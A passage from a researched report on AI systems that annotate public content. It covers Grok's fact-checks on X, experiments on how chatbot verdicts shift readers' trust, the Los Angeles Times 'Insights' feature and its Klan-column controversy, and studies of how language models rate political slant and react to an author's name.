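Grok's confirmations often give readers no source to check, though. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. Every AI-written Community Note in R Street's data had a link, so the difference probably has more to do with what X requires of each format than with what language models can do. When Grok confirms a post by citing unnamed "reports", it doesn't help the author much, because a sceptical reader still can't check the evidence.

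### How far a verdict moves readers

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Some participants saw the model's name, as users always do on X. In that group, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks, but not to Perplexity's.

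That might suggest people reject an AI system from the other political camp. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this more directly in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning perspective, and the other did the same on the right. Both had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, discussing four headlines with each. In the second, 293 people chose which of the two chatbots to use.

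| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, both chatbots | Average change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. They mattered mainly for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, where confirmation raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed distant. For false headlines, corrections worked about equally well whether or not the chatbot's politics matched the participant's, with no detectable effect. But when participants could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the one from their own side.

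The errors are more worrying. In the first experiment, wrongly calling a true headline false reduced trust by about as much as correctly calling it true increased it. If *p* is the share of verdicts that are right, the average effect on true headlines is:

> 0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*)

For true headlines, this is positive only if the chatbot is right more than 51% of the time. For false headlines, the threshold is about 37%. The chatbots were right on 80 to 91% of headlines, so they helped overall. But as an annotator's accuracy fell, it would start harming accurate authors before it started helping inaccurate ones. These thresholds assume that the headlines the chatbots got wrong were otherwise typical, which they may not be. Nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot in between, so some of the change may come from being asked again, but that can't explain why right and wrong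 verdicts moved trust in opposite directions.

The two studies are compatible if a chatbot's reputation matters more than the slant of its answers. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study were new to all their users, whereas Grok is famous and belongs to Elon Musk. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive to people who had been told it was biased against their party. A host that wants both sides to accept its annotator's verdicts may therefore have to consider the annotator's public image as well as its accuracy.

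### Errors in breaking news

Researchers noticed Grok's trouble with fast-moving events soon after it arrived on X. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), Mantzarlis lists later errors about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, although he thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

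In February 2026, the month a new war with Iran began, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact started putting a neutral question to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing each fact-check, and again afterwards. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 26 of which Grok made, alone or with other models. About four in five concerned a picture or a video. Grok described a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as a real photograph, and a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

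Full Fact counted errors without giving the total number of questions, so its results can't be used to calculate an error rate. It also asked only about claims that seemed worth a professional fact-check, which are harder than most. In Wack and Warren's sample, only about 5% of the answered questions were about whether an image or video was genuine, so a typical question to Grok is probably easier than one from Full Fact.

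OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had accessed their models through an API, which most people don't use. OpenAI added that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images. X didn't respond. The objection about access may be weaker for Grok, since in Renault and colleagues' February version the API models agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The objection about links is stronger, because a model without access to an image has to rely on the surrounding text.

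Many of the wrong answers improved after Full Fact published its article, often because the model now cited it. Grok, for example, corrected itself about a picture of burning ambulances. But it still treated a faked photograph of a human chain around a power plant in Iran as genuine. It also withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor of New York.

A test with better results fits the same pattern. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the rating company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The tools did surprisingly well, but NewsGuard already had fact-check documents for these stories, so the tools may have had published corrections to draw on.

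### The value of a published fact-check

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much such help is worth. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and asked for PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Grok wasn't among the models. The score, called macro F1, is calculated separately for each of the six ratings and then averaged. For a single rating it is:

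> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of claims with a given rating that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving that rating that received it. A perfect score on either is 1.

In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, ordinary models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models with extra reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's models, which rarely cited anything. When the researchers gave GPT-4o summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to each claim, its score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

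DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it, but their test can't quite establish that. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching claim and copying the verdict. A fairer test of reasoning would supply the evidence and leave out the verdict. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better without help. The experiment does show that even fairly old models can pass on a fact-check someone has already written, which is useful in a busy thread.

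In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median request to verify a post on X came about six hours after the post appeared, when there may be no fact-check to find. At that point, the honest answer is often that nobody has established the facts yet. But that answer can hurt an accurate author. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63. In their second, it raised trust by 0.19, so the effect may depend on how the annotator explains its uncertainty.

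## The Los Angeles Times's labels and opposing views on opinion columns

Like Grok's verdicts, the AI comments that the Los Angeles Times attaches to its own opinion columns appear without anyone approving them first. The paper launched the feature, Insights, on 3 March 2025. In *A letter to readers*, the paper's owner, Soon-Shiong (2025), presented it as a way to show "a wide range of different AI-enabled perspectives" alongside the writer's own.

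### What readers see

The same letter introduced a "Voices" label for pieces that take a stance, which can include reviews, criticism and news commentary as well as opinion columns. Insights appears on some Voices pieces but not on news articles. A button near the top of the page takes readers to the analysis at the bottom. The analysis starts with a slant label, which places the piece at one of five points from "left" to "right". A summary of the author's ideas follows, and then a list of "different views on the topic", with numbered sources.

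The slant ratings came from a partnership with Particle.News, a startup that former Twitter engineers founded in 2024, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*. Perplexity powers the summary and the opposing views.

Nobody in the newsroom edited or reviewed the analysis before publication, and the letter asked readers to report errors. Readers saw the analysis only if they pressed the button, and they didn't vote on it the way raters vote on X's notes.

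### The column about the Klan in Anaheim

Gustavo Arellano's column appeared on 25 February, six days before the launch, so the paper annotated it after publication. A hundred years earlier, Anaheim had ousted four city council members affiliated with the Ku Klux Klan, and the present council had not marked the anniversary. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history. He wanted the city's leaders to learn from the episode "how to combat tyranny and white supremacy", as The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK* quotes him.

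Under "different views", the annotator wrote that some local histories "frame the 1920s Klan as a product of 'white Protestant culture'" in reaction to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". The day after the launch, the New York Times reporter Ryan Mac posted screenshots and wrote that the AI had "well, actually"-ed the Klan. Within hours the paper removed Insights from Arellano's column but kept it on other pieces. Soon-Shiong did not know about the text until hours later, according to a CNN headline in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

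Many people read the sentence as a defence of the Klan, but Arellano didn't. According to UTS (2025), a commentary by Michael Davis of the University of Technology Sydney, he replied on 7 March that the annotator had only noted how some local accounts play the Klan down, which was the point of his column. Arellano also complained that news reports had left out the sentence's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat". The Associated Press left them out weeks later, ending the quotation at "hate-driven movement" in a report that also appeared as Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*.

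The missing words don't fully explain the reaction, though. The Decoder printed the whole sentence and still called it "a troubling defense".

Arellano's reading fits the grammar better. The word "frame" attributes the view to the local accounts, and "minimizing" criticises them for it. But the heading promises "different views", which ought to differ from the author's, and Arellano would hardly dispute that some people play down the Klan. A reader who trusts the heading will look for a claim in the sentence that contradicts him, and the only candidate is that hate didn't drive the Klan. Without the last four words, there is even less to correct that impression.

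Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, also thought people had misread the sentence, but he partly blamed the writing. He told staff in April that it was "in such a passive kind of voice and almost, like, backwards", according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*.

The sentence also didn't name any of the accounts it described, though a similar one exists. A local history in the Fullerton Observer (2019) cites Cocoltchos, a historian of the Klan in Orange County, for the view that "it wasn't exactly racism" that separated members from non-members. His reason is that white Protestants dominated the county and racism was normal there, which is a harsh judgement of the whole county and doesn't make the Klan look any better. The article adds that Anaheim's school trustees voted in 1917 to segregate Mexican children. The annotator may never have used this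 article, but a careless summary could easily turn "racism didn't set Klan members apart" into "the Klan wasn't driven by hate". If the annotation had named a historian and given his reason, readers could have told the two claims apart.

The annotator also wrote that critics think a focus on the Klan's past influence distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. Unlike the notorious sentence, this point opposes the column, because Arellano wanted the city to remember it. But the annotator didn't identify these critics, so a reader can't tell whether anyone in Anaheim had made the argument. Arellano called the annotator's other two notes "wildly out of context".

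Clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem. If the annotator had written that some local histories play down the Klan's racism and that Arellano's column objects to this, nobody could have mistaken the note for a defence of the Klan, but it would no longer have been a "different view". The format called for opposition to a column against white supremacy. If the annotator could have left the list empty, that might have been better.

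### An opposing view on documentaries

A column on AI in historical documentaries makes a fairer test, because reasonable people disagree about the subject. In *Great documentaries reveal history's truth. Unregulated AI threatens to distort it*, Antell, Jenkins and Petrucelli (2025) write as archival producers, who find and verify historical material for films. In the spring of 2023, they began to see synthetic images and audio in the documentaries they were working on. Their main example is a clip OpenAI made with its video model Sora and called "Historical footage of California during the Gold Rush". They fear that if audiences stop trusting historical images, even films that use no AI will lose credibility. They want film-makers to disclose synthetic material, and their trade group has published voluntary guidelines that more than 50 industry organisations endorse.

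Insights labelled the column "Center Left" and summarised it in three points, which are broadly accurate. It then listed four different views:

| Opposing view in Insights | What the column argues | Does it answer the column? |
|---|---|---|
| AI lets amateurs picture ancient Rome or Soviet-era Prague, which interests the public in history despite "authenticity gaps" | The tools can be fun for imagining things, but their output doesn't document anything | No, it concedes the problem of authenticity |
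| Safeguards such as forensic detection can exist alongside the technology | Documentaries need to disclose synthetic material | Partly, since reliable detection would make disclosure less necessary |
| AI mirrors existing biases and doesn't create new ones | AI recycles the limits of online media and probably amplifies its biases | Barely, because the two mostly agree |
| Regulation could stifle creative uses, such as restoring Val Kilmer's voice for *Top Gun: Maverick* | Unregulated AI threatens the historical record, and no disclosure rules are coming | Partly, but the example comes from a fiction film |

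The third view is the oddest, because the list presents as a disagreement almost the same idea that Insights' own summary attributes to the authors a few lines earlier, that AI reconstructions recycle biases from existing media and archives. The second view also undercuts itself by adding that sceptics expect detection to get harder as the technology improves.

The fourth comes closest to a real objection, at least to the column's headline. But the authors distinguish documentaries from feature films in their opening paragraphs, and they say that disclosure is "clearly crucial" for documentaries. A viewer of *Top Gun: Maverick* doesn't take it as a record of events. An opponent who had read the column closely might have raised a point the authors would need to answer, for example that warnings about AI will make audiences doubt genuine footage too, or that documentaries have long used re-enactments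 without destroying viewers' trust.

The four views read like the results of a search for arguments in favour of AI in history and film, but the authors had made a narrower claim about what documentary-makers owe their audiences. Although none of the views is offensive or obviously false, a reader could easily conclude from them that the authors want to keep amateurs from making pictures of ancient Rome.

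Something similar happened to Joan C. Williams, a law professor who argued that Democrats should learn to connect culturally with working-class voters. Insights gave the opposing view that conceding on issues such as climate or LGBTQ+ rights could demoralise the party's base. But Walfisz points out in *The end of the op-ed* that Williams had written approvingly of a change in tactics that did not abandon "full LGBTQ+ rights". The same list also included a good counter-view from the Democratic strategist James Carville, who wants the party to avoid cultural distractions and talk only about the economy. Carville disagrees with what Williams actually proposed, although both are on the same side of American politics.

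Other annotations did better. When Jackie Calmes compared the Trump administration with Hannah Arendt's account of Nazi Germany, Insights directly addressed the comparison with the claim that Trump's actions lacked the "systemic violence and ideological coherence" of Hitler's regime. For David Helvarg's column about possible cuts to the US ocean and weather agency, Insights gave Trump supporters' view that the cuts fit a wider effort to shrink government. This explains why people favour the cuts, but doesn't address whether the agency's work is worth its cost.

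These are only a few examples, and reporters chose most of them, so they can't show how often Insights missed the point. They do suggest that it had trouble with more specific arguments. Calmes made a familiar partisan argument with a ready reply, but the documentary producers and Williams made more specific ones, and an annotator that searches by topic will tend to find replies to other arguments on the same topic.

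### The case for the feature

Soon-Shiong mainly argues that a newspaper with opinions from one side becomes an echo chamber. His letter quotes the paper's mission statement, which promises to consider different perspectives, "particularly if they don't align with our own". He also wanted the Voices label to help readers tell opinion from news. Insights saves some effort for readers who want the other side of a column, since they would normally have to find a piece on the same subject in another publication.

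Matt K. Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican who had just started writing a column for the paper, told the Associated Press that he liked the added context and found the counterpoints "very fair". He was amused that Insights had labelled his latest column "center-left", apparently because it criticised Trump, but he took this as a sign that such labels don't mean much. His approval therefore supports including opposing views much more than it supports labelling a column's slant.

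Critics suspected a political motive, and some accused Soon-Shiong of trying to please Trump. He had blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, and all six people who researched and wrote its editorials had since resigned or left. He denied trying to please Trump and said that people needed to respect different opinions to "heal the nation". His motives don't determine whether the annotations help readers. But he was also looking for more conservative and moderate columnists, and a columnist who disagrees with Arellano or Williams can read the whole piece and write a signed reply.

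AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of news sources, also supported the aim. Its chief executive, John Gable, praised the paper for revealing the slant of its opinion pieces. He disclosed that AllSides had worked with the paper from November 2024 to February 2025, sharing its API and its experience rating articles with AI, but said Insights did not use AllSides technology.

Gable was much less happy with the execution. He thought bias in news reporting mattered more than bias in opinion pieces, but Insights didn't rate news articles. He also objected to using AI without human judgement. AllSides had looked at 33 articles with Insights labels and rated more than a third of them further left than the paper did. Gable worried that such labels make a left-leaning newspaper look more balanced than it is.

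AllSides has a commercial interest because it sells bias ratings and audits to newsrooms, and it recommends its own method, which combines expert panels from across the political spectrum with blind surveys of the public. The 33 articles show that the two rating systems disagreed, but not which was right. The criticism is still notable because Gable supported the feature and wanted the paper to rate columns more thoroughly, whereas many opponents objected to placing columns on a political scale at all.

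### Objections from the newsroom and the press

Matt Hamilton, vice-chair of the L.A. Times Guild, the journalists' union, said the union supported media literacy and a clear separation of news from opinion. But it objected to AI analysis "unvetted by editorial staff", which it thought would do little for trust in the media. Futurism quotes Hamilton as warning that the tool could even erode confidence. The union also thought the money would have been better spent on journalists in the field.

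The point about vetting is strong, because a newspaper publishes only a handful of columns a day. Each needs a label and perhaps seven short points, which an editor could check in a few minutes. X's AI writers process thousands of posts a day, so no editor could read all their drafts. An editor at the newspaper would probably have noticed how the Klan sentence would look under its heading. An owner who considers his opinion staff one-sided might not want them editing the replies to their own columns, but he could hire someone else.

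Review would not satisfy critics who object to the labels themselves. Mariel Garza, who had resigned as editorials editor over the Harris decision, said that writers might resent "being categorized in simple and not necessarily helpful terms". She also thought a bias meter insulted readers' intelligence. Davis doubted that the label would be much use to anyone. When he tried Insights on another column and got "Center Left", he supposed that readers with that outlook would feel at home and others would be more likely to leave than to learn anything.

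Soon-Shiong, the newspaper's owner, wanted readers to consider views they didn't hold. Benton (2025), in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that slant labels undermine that aim because they make a column less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative who might have been won over by a column about documentaries learns from the label that agreeing with the column means agreeing with the centre left. If readers respond this way, the label works against the opposing views that appear beneath it.

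Arellano was more relaxed about Insights than most of its critics, comparing it to a comments section, which readers "can engage with or not". That is a reasonable defence of an optional feature. But readers who press the button find the analysis under the newspaper's own name, which gives it an authority that a stranger's comment doesn't have.

### What became of Insights

Press reports sometimes confuse Insights with the "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong talked about in 2024. TheWrap reported in April 2025 that the paper had "moved on" from the meter, which it never launched, but was still using Insights. Becerra told staff, "Thank God there is no real bias meter," meaning a graphic display like the one AllSides uses. Insights kept its slant label, so readers still got much the same judgement in words.

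In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times still described the feature in the present tense on its Insights page and invited feedback. That suggests the paper hadn't formally ended it, though an unchanged page doesn't prove that new columns were still getting annotations.

The Times does not appear to have published data on how readers use Insights. When the Associated Press asked management how readers were responding, it got no answer, and the spokeswoman it had asked about editorial policy reportedly lost her job in layoffs before she could reply. Davis mentions that some people cancelled their subscriptions over the Klan sentence, but gives no number. Even a count of the readers who press the button would help. If very few do, Arellano is right that columnists can ignore the feature, but then the feature can't be doing much about the echo chamber.

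## Tests of AI ratings of slant and balance

AllSides and Insights could disagree about the same columns partly because a slant label can describe the author's politics, the conclusion, the wording or the choice of facts. The "center-left" label on a column by Matt K. Lewis, a Republican, seems to have been based on the column's criticism of Trump, not on Lewis's politics.

### What a slant label measures

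Wording is the easiest of these to count. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses terms that distinguish Republicans from Democrats in Congress. Across a million articles from 48 outlets, the outlets that AllSides rates as right-leaning tended to use Republicans' terms, and those it rates as left-leaning tended to use Democrats' terms. This method works for an outlet's yearly output, but a single column may contain very few such terms, and the rent-control paragraph has no obvious ones.

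*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. Two paid experts scored 3,759 articles on a seven-point scale, seeing only the title and text. They considered partisan language, closeness to either party's position, and whether an article focused on issues that matter to one party's base. The last criterion makes sense for a newspaper, which chooses among many stories every day, but it seems harsh on a columnist, who has to pick a topic.

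Language models may treat the choice of subject as a sign of slant even when they are not instructed to. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a paper on a tool for analysing news coverage, reports that its model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. Such a model could therefore rate a conservative column on climate policy as further left than it is.

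Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, looked at what drives a model's scores. GPT-4o rated segments of US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers then predicted these scores from eight features, each counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Six of them carry nearly all the weight:

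> score ≈ 50.4 + 17.1 (supports Republican views) − 10.4 (supports Democratic views) + 8.6 (criticises Democratic views) − 8.2 (criticises Republican views) + 6.8 (blames Democrats) − 9.1 (blames Republicans)

The full formula explains 73% of the variation in scores on segments the researchers had set aside for testing. Some of that fit may only reflect GPT-4o's consistency with itself, since the features came from its own explanations and it also labelled them. But all six features kept the same positive or negative relationship to the scores when the researchers used human labels.

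A segment that supports Republican views and criticises Democratic ones gets about 76, which is 26 points from the midpoint. A segment that does the reverse gets about 32, which is 18 points away. Perhaps the conservative segments were more emphatic, or perhaps the model gives conservative segments more extreme scores than equally emphatic liberal ones. The formula doesn't show which explanation is right, but the second would be unfair to conservative authors.

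The label also depends on the comparison group. Most Americans would place a column on the left if it argued that the state should keep paying for everyone's hospital care out of taxes. In Britain, where Labour and Conservative governments have both run a tax-funded health service, the same column would be close to the centre. Within the United States, readers in a heavily Democratic city might find it more moderate than the country as a whole would. AllSides specifies its comparison group by stating that its ratings are meant to reflect the average judgement of all Americans. Readers who see only "center left" above a column have to guess which group the rating assumes.

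### Slant, balance and accuracy

A text's slant doesn't determine its balance, and neither determines whether its claims are true. The rent-control column leans right and presents only one side, but its permit figure may be correct. If a columnist calls for a compromise and dismisses all other views in one sentence, the column is centrist but unbalanced. A news report that gave equal space to Los Angeles County's results and to the rumour about Spencer Pratt's missing votes would be balanced but badly misleading.

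Braghieri and colleagues say that "moderate" on their scale doesn't mean unbiased. In Dutta and colleagues' formula, fact-based reporting has a weight of almost zero. Factual style could still affect scores, because it could pull conservative segments left and liberal ones right, and the two effects would cancel out. Either way, a score near 50 doesn't show that a segment is accurate.

A newspaper can also be balanced as a whole even if its individual pieces are not, as when an opinion page runs one column from the left and one from the right. Braghieri and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation in slant lies within outlets rather than between them. At both the New York Times and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average. An annotator that guesses a column's slant from the newspaper's reputation will therefore often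 be wrong.

### Agreement with people and between models

Models without special training do poorly at sorting articles into left, centre and right. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 articles, divided equally among the three AllSides labels. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the label 48.0% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, so its agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

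> (0.480 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.22

GPT-5 was close behind, with 47.5% correct. The weakest model, Ministral 3, was right 33.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Most of the models chose "center" too often. At a newspaper with a left-leaning opinion page, this tendency would produce the error AllSides alleged at the Los Angeles Times.

Training a model on expert ratings improves its own ratings considerably. Braghieri and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma 3 on 3,033 of their labelled articles and tested it on 726 others. The rank correlation between its ratings and the experts', where 1 means an identical ordering, rose from 0.50 to 0.71. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) reports that a trained model correctly categorised over 70% of the articles that human coders saw as clearly partisan, although those should be easy to categorise.

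Perfect agreement isn't possible, because people disagree too. The two experts' original ratings had a correlation of only 0.56, and an earlier study that used online crowd workers got 0.23. But the experts placed an article on opposite sides only 6% of the time, and a third person then replaced one of the ratings.

Both experts described themselves as weakly liberal, so Braghieri and colleagues also compared their model with Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels have one rater each from the left, centre and right. Across 512 articles, the correlation was 0.83. This is good evidence that the model doesn't just reproduce two liberals' tastes. But a correlation with the panel's average doesn't show whether the right-wing raters agreed as much as the left-wing ones. The correlation would also stay the same if the model placed every article half a point too far right, even though many of the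 labels would then be wrong.

Models seem better at ranking texts than at placing them on a scale. Dutta and colleagues repeated their main analyses with models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The scales and political leanings differed between models, but the main comparisons between stations held with every model, and each model agreed with human coders about as well as GPT-4o did. *Media Bias Detector* also treats differences between articles on the same event as more informative than any single label. Insights, by contrast, labeled each column on its own, without comparing it to others.

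Agreement between models is limited evidence that their slant ratings are accurate. Most of the commercial models in Kennedy and colleagues' test largely agreed with one another but matched AllSides only modestly. They probably shared some errors, such as the drift toward "center", which checking one model against another wouldn't reveal. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) also found systematic differences between how people and models rate slant, although GPT came closest overall to the human labels.

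A model can apparently give consistent ratings across repeated runs that still differ from those of human coders, though the best evidence comes from related tasks. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models each classify statements about immigration as positive, neutral or negative ten times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, most models scored above 0.8 across their own runs, and Meta's Llama models scored almost 1. Agreement between different models averaged only about 0.61, and no model exceeded 0.56 with human coders.

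Newer models still give slightly different ratings when they rate the same text repeatedly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three of them to rate the quality of writing from 0 to 10, with 152 repetitions for each version of a text. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% of the ratings were within about 0.3 points of the average for that version. The same share fell within about 0.5 points for Gemini 4 Argon, and between 0.5 below and 0.7 above for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Variation of that size hardly matters for a column far from a boundary, but a column on the line between "center" and "center left" could get either label depending on the run.

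### The same text under another name

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model judges a statement differently depending on its supposed author. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, 4,800 in all. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

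When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance. Attributing a text to a language model changed the average by less than one point.

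Some ratings changed drastically with the author's stated nationality. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Grok 2 rated a case for universal public healthcare 95%, but 0% when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

Germani and Spitale suggest that this happens because the models associate people with their government's position and judge texts against it, not because the models are hostile to Chinese people or Americans. If so, dissenters are most at risk of lower ratings, because their arguments depart from that position. However, the experiment measured agreement rather than slant, and agreement was so high without a named source that naming one could lower it much more than raise it.

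Vallejo Vera and Driggers came closer to measuring slant. They gave language models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, showing each one without a party name and with each of four party names. The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive when it carried the Greens' name, and 17.2 points more likely to call it negative when it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party. Centre-left and centre-right names also shifted the labels, whereas human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The size of the effect depends a lot on the statistical model. In the version closest to the human study, the Greens' name made a positive label 46 points more likely for the language models and 22 points more likely for people.

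Some of this is reasonable interpretation, since a vague statement like "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But readers of a column can already see who wrote it. If the label is also based on the name, they may count the same information twice and think the text confirms what they expected of the author. Braghieri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing the outlet's name before their model rated an article. An annotator could hide the author's name for the slant rating and still use it for other decisions, such as whether a post comes from a parody account.

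The models in both experiments are old by now. Popov's were current in late 2026, and the average effects were much smaller. He used four texts of his own and changed only the author's name in the filename, collecting 10,944 ratings. This table shows how the mark changed when the filename said "Chen" instead of "Sergey":

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
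| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Overview of junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average effects are small enough that they would reassure most hosts, but the same name lowered Gemini's score for one text by 0.35 points and raised its score for another by 0.24. A small average therefore doesn't settle an author's complaint about one particular text. The scores were for writing quality, on subjects far less heated than Taiwan, so they don't show that newer models have stopped reacting to names in political arguments.

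In a second test with 90 AI-written texts and 25,920 ratings, all three models rated files labelled as an AI's work 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a human name. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that ten models also favoured work labelled as their own and marked down work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. An annotator that knows which AI tool a columnist used could make the same mistake.

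### Trust and willingness to read

Much of the evidence on readers concerns the names of news sources, which work partly as slant labels because people know roughly where Fox News or Vox stands. In a Gallup and Knight Foundation experiment, 3,081 people rated 1,645 articles, and half of the people couldn't see where an article came from. That half trusted the content significantly more, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. This suggests that a political cue can reduce trust in an article, though a famous name also carries a reputation for quality or carelessness, which a label like "center left" doesn't.

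The effect on what people choose to read looks smaller. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked clicks on an experimental news site. Of every 100 articles that partisans opened when they could see the source, 36 came from outlets sympathetic to their side, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from opposing ones. Judging by these figures, a few readers of other political leanings might leave when they saw the Los Angeles Times's label, but most probably wouldn't. Davis had supposed that such readers would tend to leave.

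Ratings of reliability have also had modest effects. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, randomly assigned some people to see reliability labels on the sources in their social feeds and search results. On average, the labels didn't improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their false beliefs, although the heaviest consumers of misinformation did read somewhat better news. A slant label gives readers less reason to avoid a source than a reliability label does, so it would be surprising if it changed reading habits much more.

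### Benton's argument about changing your mind

Joshua Benton argues that the Los Angeles Times's labels make it harder for people who read on to change their minds. For that to happen, a label has to tell readers something they didn't know, and knowing it has to make them harder to persuade.

The first condition is plausible for many readers. *Reinterpreting the Evidence on Policy Attitude Stability* draws on decades of surveys in the United States and Britain and finds that people hold stable views mainly when they know which positions go together ideologically and also agree with their party. A label could show readers which positions go together, but most would learn nothing new from one on a column about abortion, where they already know the sides. A label would matter more on the column about AI in documentaries, which many people could have read without thinking of either party, so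 Benton's argument is strongest for subjects that aren't yet partisan.

The survey evidence doesn't establish that such knowledge causes firmness, since people who follow politics closely may simply have both. An experiment described earlier supports a causal link more directly, because telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive to them. But that warning is much harsher than a label like "center left". In the experiment with left- and right-leaning chatbots, the chatbot's politics made little difference to most corrections.

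Op-eds have some persuasive power that a label could reduce. Yale News' *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018) reports two randomised experiments in which op-eds had large effects, moving Democrats and Republicans toward the writer's view by roughly the same amount. About half of the difference between readers and a control group had gone after 10 days, but views changed little between then and day 30. People can evidently accept arguments from a newspaper's opinion page without much regard to party, at least when the arguments are unlabelled.

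Coppock and Green (2022) give some reason to think that changing one's mind has milder consequences than Benton fears. In their survey experiments, a change in one attitude didn't necessarily lead to changes in related ones, even among political elites. A conservative could accept the case for disclosing synthetic images in documentaries and keep every other opinion. But Coppock and Green also found that elites may be more likely to face criticism for inconsistent positions. A public label could expose a politician or an activist to more of that criticism by making the inconsistency easier to see.

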